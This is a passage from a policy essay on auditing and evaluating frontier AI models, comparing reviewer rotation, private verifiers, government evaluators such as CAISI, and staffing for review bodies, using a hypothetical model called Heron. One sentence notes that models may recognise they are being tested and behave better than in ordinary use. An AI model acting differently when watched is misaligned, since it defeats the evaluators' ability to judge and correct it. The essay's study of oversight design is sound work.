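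A clearance could also lapse automatically whenever the model changes, as Kalkar and colleagues propose for evaluators' findings. This makes reopening a case less awkward because nobody has to call the first decision a mistake. But a new clearance may replace the old one without anyone asking whether the old one was right. Frequent small updates could also overwhelm the reviewers, and Brundage and colleagues note that experts haven't agreed on how large a change should count.

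Rotation needs a different timetable for AI. Leading developers average about two months between model releases, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so a reviewer who stayed with one developer for three years might see 18 models. A body could instead assign each new release to a different lead reviewer, who would start by reading the previous reviewer's file. Each reviewer would then expect a successor within a couple of months, and the prospect of a successor made loan officers more candid. But new reviewers have to learn the developer's systems, and there may be too few reviewers. Where rotation is impossible, Charnock and colleagues suggest that reviewers who do not work inside the developer's offices should periodically review the findings of those who do.

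An outside review after a failure should start automatically once the harm passes a set level, as US law provides for costly bank failures. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a panel of evaluators who took no part in the first evaluation examine disputed findings. A full review of the Heron case would also have to cover the regulator, including why 30 days left no time for long conversations and why nobody acted on the May notice. Outside reviewers must also control their own report. OpenAI, by contrast, could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

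### Where AI differs from banks and medicines

Few people can review or audit AI models. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier models. Many potential recruits have worked for developers. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary published by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) considers movement between developers and the government's evaluators close to unavoidable because the expertise barely exists elsewhere.

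Separate staff may therefore be less independent than they appear on an organisation chart. Kalkar and colleagues cite research describing evaluators who share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter with developers' employees. Two separate bodies could easily recruit from the same circle. The experiments by Gunia and colleagues suggest that an auditor who used to work with the reviewer may defend the reviewer's decision almost as if it were her own.

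Strict exclusions would reduce this problem but make the shortage worse. American law bars certain senior bank examiners from taking paid work at a bank they supervised until one year after leaving their agency. A similar rule for AI evaluators might deter people from taking the job. A ban on hiring anyone who had worked for a developer would exclude many of the qualified people available. Brundage and colleagues offer a compromise in which a recent employee may advise on a narrow technical question but not lead the audit, and the lead auditor may own no shares in the developer. This would suit Heron, where a former employee could explain how the memory feature works while someone else decides whether the reviewers should have tested it.

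AI models also change much faster than the things other regulators approve; a bank licence, for example, can last for decades. By the time auditors find out what went wrong in March, Heron's developer may have replaced it. That could make it easier for the reviewers to admit their mistake, since nobody would have to withdraw a popular product. But the successor may have the same fault. If the reviewers cleared it because it seemed no more dangerous than Heron, admitting the first mistake would cast doubt on the second clearance, and perhaps on several later ones.

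Auditors also need access to the version of the model that the regulator approved. A drug regulator can usually obtain another sample of the same pill, but an AI developer may have stopped running that version. Approval should therefore require the developer to keep each version, with its safeguards and settings, for as long as auditors might need it.

New staff auditing a model will not help much if they reuse the tests from the original review. Suppose those tests miss 30% of dangerous models. A second team using them would miss the same 30%. If the second team designed its own tests, and these missed 30% for unrelated reasons, only 9% of dangerous models would get past both teams. Teams with the same training and assumptions would probably miss more than 9%, even with separate tests, because they would tend to overlook the same things.

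Old tests can also lose their value as developers train on them, deliberately or not. Scale AI built a 600-question chemistry test with CAISSI (until recently CAISI), the US government's testing centre. The company's Max Fenkell said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models become too closely fitted to widely distributed tests. Governments therefore need questions that the models have never seen. An auditor comparing two versions of Heron must still give both the same test, so it makes sense to keep one private set for comparisons and write new questions to look for new faults. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than in ordinary use.

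Payment rules and written plans should carry over well to AI because they depend on the evaluators' incentives and records. Separate staff and rotation should carry over less well because they depend on a supply of qualified people who think differently from one another, which the AI field does not yet have.

### Private verifiers or government evaluators

Supporters of private verification think the government should set the goal and let specialists compete to find the best way to check whether it is met. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a version of this in which a government commission would license several private bodies, audit them periodically and decide whether to renew their licences. Developers could choose to join and would receive some legal protection in return. Fathom also wants competing verifiers, so that their methods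 can improve without a new law each time.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes this case for the FRONTIER Act. He expects the bill to attract former AI company engineers, insurance veterans and experts from government safety institutes. He thinks verifiers would do good work because they would lose clients if they had a bad reputation and could lose their licences for shoddy work. He would keep CAISI as a source of shared testing methods but leave licensing and enforcement to other officials.

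King's argument about reputation is weaker than his argument about licences. He points out that no developer wants a slow, incompetent or expensive verifier, but a developer may still want a lenient one. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that did not get the top rating for a security from one agency could take it to another. If a common fund assigned verifiers, developers could not choose lenient ones, and several firms could still compete on quality.

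Khan questions whether private assessors are needed. Governments use them when there is too much work for officials, as in the US programme that checks the security of cloud services. With only about five leading AI developers, government staff could do the assessments themselves. Khan thinks this might be quicker to set up and more independent, because the developers would not be paying the assessors. It could also keep the work close to classified information. A mix of government and private assessors might become reasonable as the number of models grows.

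Capacity matters even more when the law sets a deadline. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The rule would therefore be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Commenting on the proposal, Khan suggests either funding CAISI to match its workload or giving it a limited extension when it runs late. An extension would delay some harmless models, but a dangerous one would not be released merely because CAISI was short of staff. Even the funding in the June House draft might not be enough to prevent late reviews, because CAISI would have to compete with AI companies for experts and set up classified computing systems.

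Government evaluators also have problems with independence. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that a review is not independent if officials design it with the companies. CAISI is also exposed to political pressure. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed its new head after four days in April 2026, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the model offline, but the results apparently had little influence on that decision.

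Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. The evaluation reports could show whether CAISI's tests after a model's release ever contradicted its tests before release, but outsiders can't check while the reports stay secret.

Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government evaluator can do better with more support. It has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. OpenAI and Anthropic have published lists of weaknesses that the institute found in their models. Neither list included any found by CAISI, though CAISI may have found some that the companies didn't publish.

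Hatheway prefers a network of institutes at universities and non-profits, with their own computers and stable funding, that would test models before and after release and publish their methods and results. Each institute might be reluctant to correct its own earlier result, but another could repeat the test. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, gives outsiders a smaller role. It describes outside assessments as a way to confirm developers' own evaluations "where appropriate", which leaves much of the initiative with the companies.

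Private verifiers may worry about displeasing their clients, and government evaluators about displeasing a minister, so each could check the other's work. If private firms do the first review, government staff could re-test a random sample, and vice versa. Kalkar and colleagues add that the body that licenses verifiers should not carry out evaluations, because it would then compete with firms it can put out of business. Having a different government office run the sample tests would avoid that conflict.

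Buck, who works at Redwood Research, proposes another division in *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*. Buck distinguishes producing facts, such as how often an attack works, from judging what they mean for safety, and doubts that one organisation should do both. In Heron's case, testers would report 15 successes in 100, and separate analysts would decide whether that was acceptable. The analysts would then have a reason to defend the clearance, so a later audit would need new ones. It could keep some of the same testers for their technical knowledge, provided someone else chose the tests.

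### Starting with one combined body

Suppose a country has 40 qualified evaluators who each work ten months a year after holidays and training, for a total of 400 months of work. If each review needs eight people for six weeks, it uses 12 months of work, and 30 reviews a year use 360. That leaves 40 months for audits, the equivalent of four people, who can't cover hacking, biological weapons and models that evade human control in any depth. They could borrow a specialist for a week if one body did both reviews and audits, but a separate audit body would have to hire its own, and there may be none available.

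This is the best argument for starting with one body. A single body could also begin work sooner, developers would have to secure only one set of arrangements for sharing secrets, and everyone would learn from both reviews and accidents. If a country insisted on two bodies from the start, both might be weak.

On the same figures, if reviews took 10% longer than planned, they would use another 36 months and leave only four for audits. Reviews have deadlines and companies are impatient for the results, so audits would probably lose staff to them. Lawmakers could prevent this by reserving a share of the budget and of the specialists' time for audits.

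A shortage of evaluators also doesn't justify letting people audit their own clearances. Each review uses eight of the 40 evaluators, leaving 32 who had no part in it. The body could choose an audit leader from those 32 and let the original reviewers answer questions but not edit the findings. The director would still have an interest in defending the clearance, so the audit leader should be able to publish the report, with secrets removed, without the director's consent. A few outside evaluators could re-test a random sample of models, which would require far fewer staff than a second regulator.

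A temporary arrangement in which one body both approves and oversees models can easily become permanent. Khan warns that an institution's design is among the hardest things to change once it is in law. The combined body's staff would have good reasons to keep it together, and its director would be well placed to argue that experts were still too scarce to staff two bodies. The law could set a date, perhaps three years after the first clearance, by which the legislature must vote on whether to separate the functions.

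Before the vote, legislators would need to know whether the body's own auditors were finding its mistakes. They could have these auditors and a group of outsiders examine the same random sample of 20 cleared models without seeing each other's conclusions. If the outsiders found serious mistakes in four clearances and the auditors found none, someone should check whether the outsiders were right. If they were right and both groups had used the same evidence, the legislature would have a strong reason to move audits to another body. If both groups found the same four, it could keep the combined body and repeat the comparison later.
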